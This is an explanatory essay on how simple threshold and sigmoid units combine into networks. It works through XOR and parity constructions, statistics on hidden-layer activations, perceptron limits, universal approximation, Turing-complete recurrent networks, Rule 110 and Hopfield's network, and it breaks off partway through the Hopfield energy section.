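# How simple units produce complex behaviour, and what statistics can tell us about hidden layers

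## Units, hidden layers and activation vectors

An artificial neural network is a system of simple computing units that pass numbers to one another along connections of different strengths. In 1943, the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts described networks of this kind as a simplified model of nerve cells. Today's large language models belong to the same family but are much larger and have a more complex layout.

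A single unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results, and passes the sum through a fixed function. Networks of units can restore a damaged memory, read text aloud or hold a conversation, though no single unit does any of these things. No one assigns a meaning to most of the units. When a network learns from examples, the examples specify the correct values only for its outputs. The hidden units, which lie between the inputs and outputs, take on whatever values help produce those outputs. Researchers therefore have to use the hidden units' values to infer what they contribute, mainly with statistical tools.

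### The unit

A unit receives n numbers, x₁ to xₙ. It multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products, adds one more number (the bias, b) and applies a function f to the total:

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The result, a, is the unit's activation. A larger input raises the sum if its weight is positive and lowers it if its weight is negative. In *Neural Networks*, a chapter of their textbook on language processing, Jurafsky and Martin (2024) give the example of a unit with weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 and a bias of 0.5. For the inputs 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, the sum is 0.10 + 0.18 + 0.09 + 0.50 = 0.87. Their f here is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and it turns 0.87 into 0.70.

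Other choices of f are common. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, leaves a positive sum as it is and replaces a negative one with 0. A threshold unit gives 1 if the sum is above 0 and gives 0 otherwise. The worked examples below use threshold units, because a reader can check them by hand. (Some authors write a threshold where others write a bias. A unit that comes on when its weighted inputs exceed 1.5 is the same thing as a unit with a bias of −1.5.)

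The function f must be nonlinear. If it returned the sum unchanged, a unit fed by other units would compute a weighted sum of weighted sums, which is another weighted sum of the original inputs, so any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single layer. For this reason, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985), in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, ruled out linear functions for the networks they wanted to train.

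### Layers and their meanings

Units usually stand in layers. In a feedforward network, the simplest arrangement, activations travel from the input layer towards the output layer and never back. Any layer between those two is a hidden layer. One formula covers all the units of a hidden layer at once:

h = f(Wx + b)

Here x is the list of inputs, W is a table of weights with one row for each hidden unit, b is now the list of their biases, and f acts on each entry separately. The list h is the layer's activation vector for that input. If a layer has two units, with activations 0.2 and 0.7, its activation vector is (0.2, 0.7), which is a point on a graph with one axis per unit. A layer of a thousand units gives a point in a thousand-dimensional space, where we calculate averages and distances the same way as in two dimensions.

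A modeller chooses what the input and output units stand for. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* gives the example of a network built to classify animals. One input unit stands for "has hooves" and another for "swims", while the output units stand for "horse", "pig" and so on. The modeller settles this code before training begins, and an output can be right or wrong only because of this code. If the network receives the features of a horse and the horse unit stays near 0, the error is the difference between that unit's target value and its actual value.

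No such code exists for the hidden units, which Rumelhart and colleagues describe as having "no specified target". Their training procedure, backpropagation, calculates how much each hidden unit contributed to the error at the outputs and adjusts the weights accordingly, without ever comparing a hidden activation with a desired value. The weights have no labels either. In *Connectionism and the Emergence of Mind*, Flusberg and McClelland (2014) point out that information about many different associations may pass through the same weights, so a weight's value does not itself stand for anything in the world.

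### Local and distributed representation

A hidden layer would be easy to interpret if each unit stood for one thing. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) calls this a local representation and contrasts it with a distributed representation, in which each item is a pattern of activity over many units and each unit takes part in the patterns for many items.

Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network that turned a local code into a distributed one. It had eight input units, three hidden units and eight output units, so all information about the input had to pass through the three hidden units. Each input pattern switched on a single input unit, and the task was to switch on the matching output unit. Three on/off units have exactly eight combinations, so a binary code would just fit. The trained network came close to a binary code but also used halfway values.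 Its hidden vector was (0.5, 0, 0) for the first pattern, (1, 1, 0) for the third and (0, 0, 0.5) for the eighth. The middle hidden unit was on for the second, third, fourth and fifth patterns and off for the rest. It is hard to say what that unit "means" by itself, because its activation only halves the list of candidates and the other two units are needed to identify the pattern.

In a distributed code, learning about one thing can also change the network's output for things with similar activation patterns. Hinton and colleagues give the example of a network that learns that chimpanzees like onions. Training changes the weights on connections from the units active for "chimpanzee". If the pattern for "gorilla" uses many of the same units, the network's output for gorillas changes too. In a local code, the gorilla unit has its own weights, so the output for gorillas doesn't change unless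 the designer adds another mechanism. Similarity between activation vectors is worth measuring because it affects how the network responds to new inputs.

Whether a code is local or distributed depends on what it is taken to represent. The animal classifier's input code is local for features, because each feature has its own unit, but distributed for animals, because a horse is represented by a pattern over units that are also used for pigs. Hidden layers often have no local code even for features, since, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, particular hidden units often have no input feature that they alone respond to.

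### Two networks for exclusive-or

The exclusive-or function (XOR) takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that no single threshold unit can compute it. The difficulty is that the inputs 01 and 10 differ in both digits but need the same output, while 00 and 01 differ in only one digit but need different outputs. A hidden layer can represent the inputs so that their similarities suit the task, and it can do so in more than one way.

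Solution A has two hidden units that both give each input a weight of 1. Hidden unit 1 has a bias of −0.5, so it comes on if at least one input is on (logical OR). Hidden unit 2 has a bias of −1.5, so it comes on only if both inputs are on (logical AND). The output unit gives hidden unit 1 a weight of 1 and hidden unit 2 a weight of −1, with a bias of −0.5, so it computes "OR but not AND".

In solution B, hidden unit 1 gives the first input a weight of 1 and the second a weight of −1, with a bias of −0.5, so it comes on when only the first input is on. Hidden unit 2 has the two weights swapped, so it comes on when only the second input is on. The output unit gives both hidden units a weight of 1, again with a bias of −0.5, so it comes on if either hidden unit does.

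| Input | Correct output | Hidden vector, solution A | Hidden vector, solution B | Sum at the output unit (A and B alike) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | −0.5 |
| 01 | 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | +0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | +0.5 |
| 11 | 0 | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | −0.5 |

Both networks are correct on every input and produce the same sums at the output unit, so no test of inputs and outputs could tell them apart. In the hidden layer, solution A gives 01 and 10 the same vector and keeps 00 and 11 apart. Solution B gives the same vector to 00 and 11 instead, and separates 01 from 10. The networks also respond differently to damage, since fixing hidden unit 2 at 0 turns solution A into an OR network but leaves solution B responding only to 10.

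These weights were set by hand, but training produces the same kind of variety. Rumelhart and colleagues first drew an XOR network with direct connections from inputs to output and one hidden unit, which computed AND. Then they trained a network with the same layout. After 558 passes through the four patterns, its hidden unit came on only when neither input was on, which they called a "mirror image" of their own design. Jurafsky and Martin present another version with two ReLU hidden units, whose vectors for the four inputs are (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1). Like solution A, it gives 01 and 10 the same vector.

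### The basic statistics

Someone who has only the hidden vectors of A and B, with no names such as OR or AND for the units, can describe those vectors with a few standard quantities.

The mean is the average activation of each unit over the inputs. It is (0.75, 0.25) for solution A and (0.25, 0.25) for solution B. A unit's variance is the average squared difference between its activation and its mean. All four hidden units have the same variance, 0.1875, because each takes one value for three inputs and the other value for the fourth.

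The covariance of two units is the average, over all inputs, of the product of their deviations from their means. It is positive if the two units tend to rise together and negative if one tends to rise as the other falls. In solution A it is +0.0625, because the AND unit is never on without the OR unit. In solution B it is −0.0625, because the two units are never on together.

Distance compares two inputs rather than two units. It is usually the straight-line distance between their activation vectors, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding entries. In solution A the distance between 01 and 10 is 0 and the distance between 00 and 11 is √2, or about 1.41. In solution B these two distances are swapped. The other four pairs of inputs are at distance 1 in both networks. Cluster analysis, which groups items by such distances, would start by joining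 01 with 10 in solution A and 00 with 11 in solution B.

Distances matter to the next layer for a simple reason. If two activation vectors are a distance d apart, the sums they produce at any unit above them differ by at most d times the length of that unit's weight vector. Vectors that lie close together can therefore produce very different sums only if the weights are large. (A threshold unit may still switch on a tiny difference, if the sums fall on either side of 0.)

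A principal component is a direction in activation space. The first is the direction along which the points vary most, the second is the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to the first, and so on for as many dimensions as there are. Researchers use the first few components to picture a space with too many dimensions to draw. If two units have equal variance and nonzero covariance, the components lie along the diagonals. The variance along the diagonal (1, 1) is the variance of one unit plus the covariance, and along (1, −1) it is the variance of one unit minus the covariance. If the covariance is zero, every direction has the same variance.

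For solution A this gives a variance of 0.25 along (1, 1) and 0.125 along (1, −1). The first principal component therefore accounts for two thirds of the total variance. A point's position on it depends on the sum of the two activations, which is 0, 1, 1 and 2 for the four inputs and so equals the number of inputs that are on. This sum does not give the answer to XOR, because no single cut-off separates the 1s from both the 0 and the 2. The second component does give the answer, because position on it depends on the difference between the activations, which is 0, 1, 1 and 0.

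In solution B the diagonals swap roles. The first component, again with two thirds of the variance, follows the difference between the activations, which is 0, −1, 1 and 0 and shows which input is on alone. The sum, 0, 1, 1 and 0, is again both the answer to XOR and the smaller component. Keeping only the largest component of either network would therefore discard the one direction that the output unit uses. These examples show that the variance along a direction doesn't determine its importance for the output, but four points and hand-picked weights can't show how often this happens in real networks.

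The shares of variance are also identical in A and B, although the codes differ. In both networks the points form the same right-angled triangle, with two inputs sharing the right-angled corner. Telling the networks apart requires a statistic that depends on which input sits at which corner, such as the distances between named inputs.

All of these numbers depend on the choice of inputs as well as on the network. If the input 11 is missing from the sample, hidden unit 2 of solution A never comes on, so its variance is 0 and it looks idle, even though its weights are unchanged.

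### From two hidden units to many

Both networks compute XOR through the arrangement of their units. No hidden unit computes it alone, and the output unit only combines the hidden units' outputs. Flusberg and McClelland call such properties emergent, meaning that they do not reduce to the behaviour of any simpler element in isolation, and apply the idea to perception, memory and language. In 1948 Alan Turing wrote, in a line that Jurafsky and Martin use as an epigraph, that machines of this kind, built from simple units, can show very complicated behaviour when they have a large number of units. Since McCulloch and Pitts, researchers have studied how simple units combine to produce complex behaviour and how many units it takes.

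For the XOR networks above, the names of the hidden units came first and the activation vectors followed from them. A researcher studying a trained network has the vectors, often for thousands of units at once, but no names for the units, and has to find out how much can truthfully be said about the hidden layer.

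## What networks of threshold units can compute, and how many units it takes, 1943 to 1969

In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, McCulloch and Pitts (1943) modelled a nerve cell as a unit that either fires or stays silent at each time step. A cell fires if, one step earlier, enough of its excitatory connections were active and none of its inhibitory connections were. Because a cell has only two states, its activity can represent a statement that is true or false, and logic can be used to analyse the behaviour of a whole network.

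### Logic from threshold units

The threshold units of the previous section differ slightly from these cells, because a negative weight only subtracts from the sum, while an inhibitory connection prevents a cell from firing whatever its other inputs. McCulloch and Pitts proved that both kinds of network can do the same things, although an equivalent network of the other kind may take longer to respond.

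Solution A to XOR already had one unit for OR and one for AND. A unit with one weight of −1 and a bias of 0.5 computes NOT, since it comes on only when its input is off. The 1943 model has "A and not B" but no NOT cell, because every cell needs some excitation to fire. A network of these cells without loops can therefore compute a function only if the answer is 0 when all inputs are off. Allowing a positive bias removes this restriction.

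These pieces are enough to compute any Boolean function, meaning any rule that takes a list of 0s and 1s and returns 0 or 1. One way is to give each input pattern whose answer is 1 its own hidden unit. That unit has a weight of 1 from every input that should be on, a weight of −1 from every input that should be off, and a bias that makes the sum positive only for an exact match. For the pattern 101, the weights are 1, −1 and 1 and the bias is −1.5, so the sum is 0.5 for 101 and −0.5 or less for every other pattern. The output unit computes OR over the hidden units. Twenty inputs have 1,048,576 patterns, and this method may need a hidden unit for a large share of them.

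McCulloch and Pitts also made use of the delay between cells. Their example is an illusion in which a cold object held briefly to the skin feels warm, while longer contact feels cold. Apart from the skin's heat and cold receptors, their network has four cells. One repeats the cold receptor's signal a step late. Another fires if the delayed signal is on and the cold receptor is off, which happens when cold has just ended. The cell for the sensation of heat fires after either this cell or the heat receptor, and the cell for the sensation of cold fires if the cold has lasted two steps. (By the same equations, the heat cell also fires when a long spell of cold ends.)

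### Loops and memory

None of these networks can hold an input for longer than it takes to pass through the layers, but a network with a loop can. Suppose a unit has a weight of 1 from an input, a weight of 1 from its own output and a bias of −0.5. A single pulse turns it on, and its own output then keeps it on. From its activation we can tell that a pulse arrived at some point, but not when.

A network of N threshold units has at most 2ᴺ patterns of activity, so its memory is finite however long it runs. Computer scientists call a machine that moves among a fixed number of states a finite automaton. Siegelmann (1993), in *Foundations of Recurrent Neural Networks*, shows how to turn any finite automaton into a network with loops, using three units per state and two more for the output.

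A Turing machine is an idealised computer that follows a finite set of rules but reads and writes on a tape of unlimited length. McCulloch and Pitts stated that their networks could compute everything a Turing machine can if they had such a tape and the means to read and write on it. Without the tape, a network with loops can compute only some of what a Turing machine can.

### The perceptron's learning rule

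All of this assumes that a designer chooses the connections. In *Principles of Neurodynamics* (1962), the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt based a theory of brain mechanisms on the perceptron, a learning machine whose output is a threshold unit. Its learning rule takes labelled examples one at a time and changes the weights and bias only when the output is wrong. If the output is 0 and should be 1, the rule adds each input to its weight and adds 1 to the bias. If the output is 1 and should be 0, it subtracts the same amounts.

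The rule learns OR after four corrections if both weights and the bias start at 0 and the examples come in the order 00, 01, 10, 11. On the first pass, the unit wrongly gives 0 for 01, so the weights become 0 and 1 and the bias becomes 1. On the second pass, it wrongly gives 1 for 00, which returns the bias to 0, and then wrongly gives 0 for 10, which makes both weights 1 and the bias 1. On the third pass, it wrongly gives 1 for 00 again, and the bias returns to 0. The fourth pass has no errors.

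If some set of weights classifies all the examples correctly, the rule will find one. The proof treats the bias as the weight on an extra input that is always 1. Let w* be a list of weights of length 1 that gives a sum of at least γ for every example whose answer is 1, and at most −γ for every example whose answer is 0. Each correction moves the current weights at least γ further in the direction of w*, so after k corrections their length is at least kγ. A correction happens only when the current sum has the wrong sign or is 0, so it adds at most R² to the squared length, where R is the length of the longest input. After k corrections the length is therefore at most R√k. Since kγ ≤ R√k, k is at most R²/γ². For OR, the weights 2/3, 2/3 and −1/3 give γ = 1/3, and R² is 3, so the rule makes at most 27 corrections.

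Rosenblatt's usual design had a middle layer between the sensors and the output unit, but the connections into that layer were set at random and never changed. The learning rule trained only the last set of weights, and its guarantee holds only if the middle layer's outputs happen to make the task possible for a single unit.

### What a single unit cannot compute

XOR fails this condition when the unit receives the two inputs directly. If the weights are w₁ and w₂ and the bias is b, outputting 0 for 00 and 11 requires b ≤ 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0. Outputting 1 for 01 and 10 requires w₂ + b > 0 and w₁ + b > 0. Adding the first pair gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0, while adding the second pair gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. No weights and bias satisfy both, so the perceptron rule will keep adjusting them forever.

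A threshold unit divides the space of inputs with a straight line, or with a flat surface (a hyperplane) if there are more than two inputs. A single-layer perceptron can correctly classify only linearly separable sets, which are sets that such a line or surface can separate (Reed and Marks, 1999, *Neural Smithing*). The On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) lists how many Boolean functions have this property in its entry *Number of threshold functions of n or fewer variables*.

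| Inputs | All Boolean functions | Functions a single unit can compute | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 14 | 87.5% |
| 3 | 256 | 104 | 40.6% |
| 4 | 65,536 | 1,882 | 2.9% |
| 5 | 4,294,967,296 | 94,572 | 0.002% |

With two inputs, the only exceptions are XOR and its opposite. With five, nearly everything is an exception.

The same kind of counting gives a lower limit on the number of units a network needs to compute most Boolean functions. A threshold unit with m inputs can compute at most 2 to the power m² functions (for m of 2 or more). In a loop-free network with n inputs and s units, no unit has more than n + s inputs, so networks of this size can compute at most 2 to the power s(n + s)² functions. There are 2 to the power 2ⁿ Boolean functions of n inputs. For 30 inputs, 2ⁿ is about 1.07 billion, while s(n + s)² for 900 units is about 0.78 billion. Networks of 900 threshold units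 can therefore compute only a tiny fraction of the functions of 30 inputs, whatever their wiring and weights. The argument is crude, and it doesn't identify any particular function that needs so many units.

### Why parity is hard for simple perceptrons

In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert (1969) looked for particular tasks that are hard. They chose the simplest parallel machines they could find that still did something nontrivial, and these had no loops. Their perceptron is more general than a single unit fed by raw inputs. It first computes a set of partial predicates, each of which can be any yes-or-no function of some of the inputs, and then applies a threshold to a weighted sum of the results. The lecture notes *Minsky and Papert's Analysis* define a perceptron's order as the largest number of inputs that any one of its partial predicates may examine.

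Parity is true when the number of active inputs is odd, and for two inputs it is XOR. The central theorem is that parity on n inputs requires order n, which means at least one partial predicate must depend on every input. Parity therefore cannot be computed by adding up the results of local checks.

The proof uses symmetry. Shuffling the inputs doesn't change parity, so if any set of weights works, the average of that set over all shuffles works too. After averaging, the weighted sum depends only on m, the number of active inputs. If no predicate examines more than k inputs, that sum is a polynomial in m of degree at most k. For parity, the polynomial must be positive when m is odd and zero or negative when m is even. It therefore has at least n roots between 0 and n, counting repeated roots, so its degree must be at least n.

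Even when a perceptron can use predicates of every size, its weights can become unwieldy. For three inputs, one formula for parity is x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2(x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃) + 4x₁x₂x₃, where each product is a predicate for "all of these inputs are on". For 20 inputs, the same formula has 1,048,575 terms, and its largest coefficient has a size of 524,288. In Daily Papert's *Linear Separation and Learning*, Minsky and Papert note that the coefficients for parity may take much more storage than a plain list of the inputs to accept.

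### Parity with a hidden layer

A hidden layer of threshold units makes parity easy to compute if each unit receives all the inputs. For three inputs, three hidden units are enough. Every weight from an input is 1 and the biases are −0.5, −1.5 and −2.5, so unit k comes on when at least k inputs are on. The output unit has weights of +1, −1 and +1 and a bias of −0.5.

| Active inputs | Hidden vector | Sum at the output unit | Output |
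|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0, 0) | −0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | +0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | (1, 1, 0) | −0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | (1, 1, 1) | +0.5 | 1 |

Each further active input turns on one more hidden unit, whose weight cancels or restores the total. The same design computes the parity of n inputs with n hidden units, and for n = 2 it is solution A to XOR from the previous section. No hidden unit comes close to computing parity alone. Units 1 and 3 each give the correct answer on five of the eight inputs, and unit 2 on only two.

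The number of units needed to compute parity depends heavily on the design. The pattern-by-pattern recipe gives each odd pattern, meaning one with an odd number of active inputs, its own AND unit. No two-layer AND/OR design can use fewer units, because an AND unit that ignored any input would accept even patterns as well as odd ones. A chain of units that all receive the inputs directly can be far smaller. For 20 inputs, five units are enough. The first comes on if at least 16 inputs are active and subtracts 16 from the sum at every later unit. The next does the same with 8, then 4, then 2, and the last unit comes on if 1 is left over. Together, the units' outputs give the number of active inputs in binary, and the last digit is the parity.

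A network with a loop needs even fewer units if the inputs arrive one at a time. The difference between two units' activations stores the parity of the inputs received so far. At each step, both units add the new input to that difference. The first turns on if the total is at least 1, and the second turns on if it is 2. A third unit outputs the final difference.

| Design for the parity of 20 inputs | Units | Time |
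|---|---|---|
| One AND unit for each odd pattern, then OR | 524,289 | 2 layers |
| Hidden units for "at least k inputs on" | 21 | 2 layers |
| Chain that counts in binary | 5 | 5 layers |
| Loop that takes one input per step | 3 | 21 steps |

The function is the same in every row, but the number of units ranges from three to more than half a million, depending on the kind of unit, the depth and the time allowed. In the 1980s Johan Håstad and others proved that if the number of layers stays fixed, the number of AND, OR and NOT gates needed for parity grows exponentially with a power of n.

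### Approximating continuous functions

Most practical tasks have inputs and outputs that vary continuously, so the question becomes how closely a network can approximate a function. In 1989 George Cybenko proved that a single hidden layer of sigmoid units, with a weighted sum as its output, can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs as closely as desired. Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White proved a similar result the same year for a broad class of S-shaped functions. Researchers call such results universal approximation theorems.

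With one input, a sigmoid unit with a very large weight is almost a step, and a weighted sum of steps is a staircase that can follow any continuous curve. If the curve's slope is never steeper than 1, about 50 steps keep the error below 0.01 over the range from 0 to 1. Extending this method to ten inputs, with 50 divisions along each, would require a grid of about 10¹⁷ cells. Cybenko proved his theorem without constructing a network. He supposed that these networks could not approximate some continuous function as closely as desired, and derived a contradiction. His proof shows that some finite number of units is enough, but it doesn't give a useful estimate of that number.

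In 1993 Andrew Barron bounded the error of networks of sigmoid units in approximating functions for which a certain quantity C is finite. C is the sum of the strengths of the function's component waves, each multiplied by its frequency. On a ball of radius r, some network with n units has a mean squared error of at most (2rC)²/n. The typical error falls as 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many units. A function of this kind is an average over a huge population of units and, as in an opinion poll, the average of a random sample of n units has a squared error that shrinks as 1/n.

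That rate doesn't depend on the number of inputs, d. Barron also showed that if the n functions in a weighted sum are chosen in advance, the worst-case squared error across this class can fall no faster than n to the power −2/d. This is a strong argument for training the hidden layer rather than leaving it fixed as Rosenblatt did. But C can grow exponentially with d, in which case the bound is of little practical use.

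Depth can save units here too. A hidden layer of two ReLU units can compute a tent-shaped function, which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as the input goes from 0 to 1. Adding a second identical layer gives two tents, a third gives four, and ten layers, with 20 units in all, give a zigzag with 1,024 straight pieces. In a single hidden layer, each ReLU unit adds at most one bend, so the same zigzag needs at least 1,023 units. Matus Telgarsky used zigzags like this in the mid-2010s to prove that some deep networks have no shallow equivalent of reasonable size. In 2016 Ronen Eldan and Ohad Shamir found functions that a modest network with two hidden layers can approximate, but that a network with one hidden layer can approximate only if its width grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Both results concern functions chosen to show the gap, so they don't show how often the tasks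 people care about have this structure.

### A universal computer in 886 units

A universal Turing machine can run any program written on its tape. In *Turing Computability with Neural Nets* (1991), Siegelmann and Sontag showed that a network with loops and fewer than 100,000 units can simulate such a machine without an external tape. They reduced the number to 1,058 in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets* (1992), and the later journal version gives 886.

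Their units use a ramp in place of a threshold. It leaves any sum between 0 and 1 unchanged, and replaces a negative sum with 0 and a sum above 1 with 1. This lets the network store an unlimited tape in a fixed number of activations. Splitting the tape at the machine's current position gives two stacks, each with the symbol nearest the split on top. The network stores each stack as one fraction in base 4, with the digit 1 for a stored 0 and the digit 3 for a stored 1. The stack 1, 0, 1 becomes 3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64 = 55/64.

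The network reads the top symbol of a stack q by computing 4q − 2 and applying the ramp. For q = 55/64 the sum is about 1.44, so the result is 1. It removes that 1 by computing 4q − 3, which gives 7/16, the code for the remaining stack 0, 1. It adds a new 1 on top by computing q/4 + 3/4. Base 4 leaves a gap between stacks with 0 on top, which lie below 1/2, and stacks with 1 on top, which are at least 3/4. The ramp needs that gap to output exactly 0 for the first group and exactly 1 for the second.

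In Siegelmann's breakdown of the 886 units, the simulated machine has two stacks and 84 internal states. Each stack has three possible readings (empty, 0 on top or 1 on top), which gives nine combinations for each state, and 9 × 84 = 756 units detect them. Another 84 units record the current state and 30 handle the remaining stack operations, for a total of 870. Input and output take 16 more. She called the estimate "very conservative" and expected a more careful design to need far fewer units.

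The weights are simple fractions, but the activations need unlimited precision because each symbol on the tape takes up two more binary digits. A standard 64-bit floating-point number has 53 significant binary digits, enough for about 26 symbols. *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021) also objects that storing a whole tape in single units soon runs into the limits of the hardware.

Siegelmann also showed that this result depends strongly on the precision of the weights. With integer weights, her networks are only finite automata, like the networks of 1943. With fractional weights, they are as powerful as Turing machines. With arbitrary real weights and exponential time, they can recognise any set of strings, including sets that no computer can recognise, because one weight with infinitely many digits can hold an infinite table of answers. Precision matters much less in a feedforward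 network of fixed depth. For tasks with on/off inputs and outputs, Maass (1997), in *Bounds for the Computational Power and Learning Complexity of Analog Neural Nets*, proved that threshold networks with weights of only −1, 0 and 1 can replace a wide class of networks with real weights, though the replacements are somewhat larger and deeper.

Later designs are much smaller, but their unit counts are not directly comparable. *On the Computational Complexity and Formal Hierarchy of Second Order Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) cites an earlier figure of 40 units and claims 11, still with unlimited precision and with connections that multiply activations together. Hobbs and Siegelmann (2015), in *Implementation of universal computation via small recurrent finite precision neural networks*, used 52 fixed-precision units, but simulated a machine with bounded memory. Chung and Siegelmann, in *Turing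 Completeness of Bounded-Precision Recurrent Neural Networks*, removed that bound with 54 fixed-precision units and a memory module that adds units when it is full, so the number of units grows with the length of the computation.

### Finding and reading the weights

The number of units a network needs depends on the task, the depth and the numerical precision, so a figure such as 886 or 11 means little unless all three are stated. The proofs also don't show whether training would find suitable weights. In 1988 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest showed that deciding whether any weights fit a given set of examples is NP-complete, even for a network with two hidden threshold units and one output unit. This means that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. Training can still succeed on particular tasks. *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs* (2018) found that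 the LSTM, a network with loops and a special memory cell, can easily count with limited precision, and that trained LSTMs do learn to count.

A proof that some network can do a task also doesn't show how a particular network does it. McCulloch and Pitts pointed out that for any function their loop-free networks can compute, an indefinite number of differently wired networks compute it, and that behaviour therefore doesn't reveal the wiring. Wolfram, in *A New Kind of Science*, likewise describes suitable weights as "typically far from unique". Like the two XOR networks, the four networks for 20-input parity give identical answers but use their inner units differently. The units represent whole patterns in one network, thresholds on a count in another, binary digits in a third and a running total in the fourth.

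## How local rules produce behaviour of the whole network, 1970 to 1985

All ordinary matter obeys a few fundamental laws, but in *More Is Different* (1972), the solid-state physicist Philip Anderson argued that this does not mean scientists can use those laws to work out how large objects behave. He supported his argument with molecules of increasing size. An ammonia molecule is a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the tip and three hydrogen atoms at the base. The nitrogen slips through the base about 30 billion times a second and turns the pyramid inside out, so neither form lasts. Hydrogen phosphide is twice as heavy and does this at a tenth of the rate. A sugar molecule made by a living thing has about 40 atoms and never turns inside out at normal temperatures.

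The laws that matter for a sugar molecule treat left and right alike, yet the molecule has a lasting handedness. Anderson called this broken symmetry. Handedness is a coarse-grained variable, a quantity that depends on many parts and lets us predict something about the whole without describing each part. Finding a good one can be hard even for people who know all the laws. Physicists knew every law they needed to explain superconductivity 30 years before they explained it.

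Artificial networks raise the same problem, because their designers know each unit's rule exactly but may still be unable to predict what the whole network will do.

### Rule 110

A cellular automaton is a row or grid of cells that all update at once by the same local rule. In the automaton called Rule 110, each cell in a row is 0 or 1, and its next value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours.

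| Left, centre and right cell | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next value of the centre cell | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The bottom row, 01101110, is the number 110 in binary. Cook (2009), in *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation*, puts the rule in words: a 0 becomes 1 if the cell to its right is 1, and a 1 becomes 0 if both its neighbours are 1. Starting from a single 1, the first seven updates are:

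| Step | Row |
|---|---|
| 0 | 00000001 |
| 1 | 00000011 |
| 2 | 00000111 |
| 3 | 00001101 |
| 4 | 00011111 |
| 5 | 00110001 |
| 6 | 01110011 |
| 7 | 11010111 |

Between steps 2 and 3, for example, the 0 just left of the run of 1s turns on and the middle 1 turns off. Two threshold units per cell can compute the rule. One detects 111, and the other gives a weight of 1 to the centre and right cells and a weight of −2 to the 111 detector, with a bias of −0.5. Rule 110 is therefore equivalent to a network of threshold units that uses the same few weights at every position.

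According to Wolfram Science, Stephen Wolfram suspected by 1985 that this rule could carry out any computation. His former assistant Matthew Cook published a proof in 2004, in *Universality in Elementary Cellular Automata*. The proof relies on gliders, small patterns that travel across a regular background and keep their shape until they collide. Cook first translated a Turing machine into a simpler system that reads a string of Ys and Ns from the front while cycling through a fixed list of strings. Whenever it reads a Y, it adds the current string from the list to the end of the string it is reading. He then encoded that system in the starting row. The middle of the row contains the data, a repeating pattern on the right contains the list, and a repeating pattern on the left supplies gliders at the required times. The sequence 01101001101000 eventually appears if and only if the Turing machine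 halts. The original construction seemed to need exponentially more time than the machine it imitated, but Turlough Neary and Damien Woods showed in 2006 that polynomial time is enough.

The program is in the arrangement of cells in the starting row, and simple statistics can miss it. *Wolfram's Classification and Computation in Cellular Automata Classes III and IV* (2012) gives a formula for the share of cells that are on. If that share is p and neighbouring cells are independent, the share after one update is 2p(1 − p)² + 3p²(1 − p). The first term covers the two patterns with a single 1 that produce a 1, and the second covers the three patterns with two 1s that do. Applying the formula repeatedly gives a share of about 0.618. But neighbouring cells aren't independent. The background that gliders cross, for example, consists of copies of 00010011011111, and an update only shifts it four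 cells to the left. Its share of 1s stays at 8/14, or 0.571, while the formula gives 0.630 after one update. Even an exact share would be of little help, since two rows with the same share can contain different programs.

### Hopfield's network

A much better statistic exists for the network that the physicist John Hopfield described ten years after Anderson's essay. In *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, Hopfield (1982) asked whether memory could arise from many simple units as magnetism arises from many atoms. He wanted a content-addressable memory, which retrieves a whole item from part of it. For example, it should complete a journal reference from the second author's surname and the year, even if the surname was misspelt.

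Every unit in the network can connect to every other. The description below uses units with the values +1 and −1. Hopfield mostly used 1 and 0 but pointed out that +1 and −1 have advantages. If sⱼ is the activation of unit j and wᵢⱼ is the weight from unit j to unit i, the input to unit i is

hᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼsⱼ

where the sum covers all units other than i. Units update one at a time in random order. A unit becomes +1 if its input is positive and −1 if its input is negative, and it keeps its value if the input is 0. Hopfield avoided updating all units together because he saw no evidence that the brain has a common clock.

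To store a set of patterns, the designer sets the weights directly:

wᵢⱼ = Σ ξᵢξⱼ

The sum runs over the stored patterns, and ξᵢ is the value of unit i in a pattern. Each pattern therefore adds 1 to the weight between two units if their values match, and subtracts 1 if they differ. No unit is connected to itself. The rule is a version of an idea from the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed in 1949 that connections strengthen between nerve cells that are active together.

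### Why the energy never rises

Hopfield defined a quantity for the whole network that he called E, by analogy with the energy of a magnet:

E = −Σ wᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ

The sum counts each pair of units once. The energy is low if units joined by positive weights have the same value and units joined by negative weights have opposite values.

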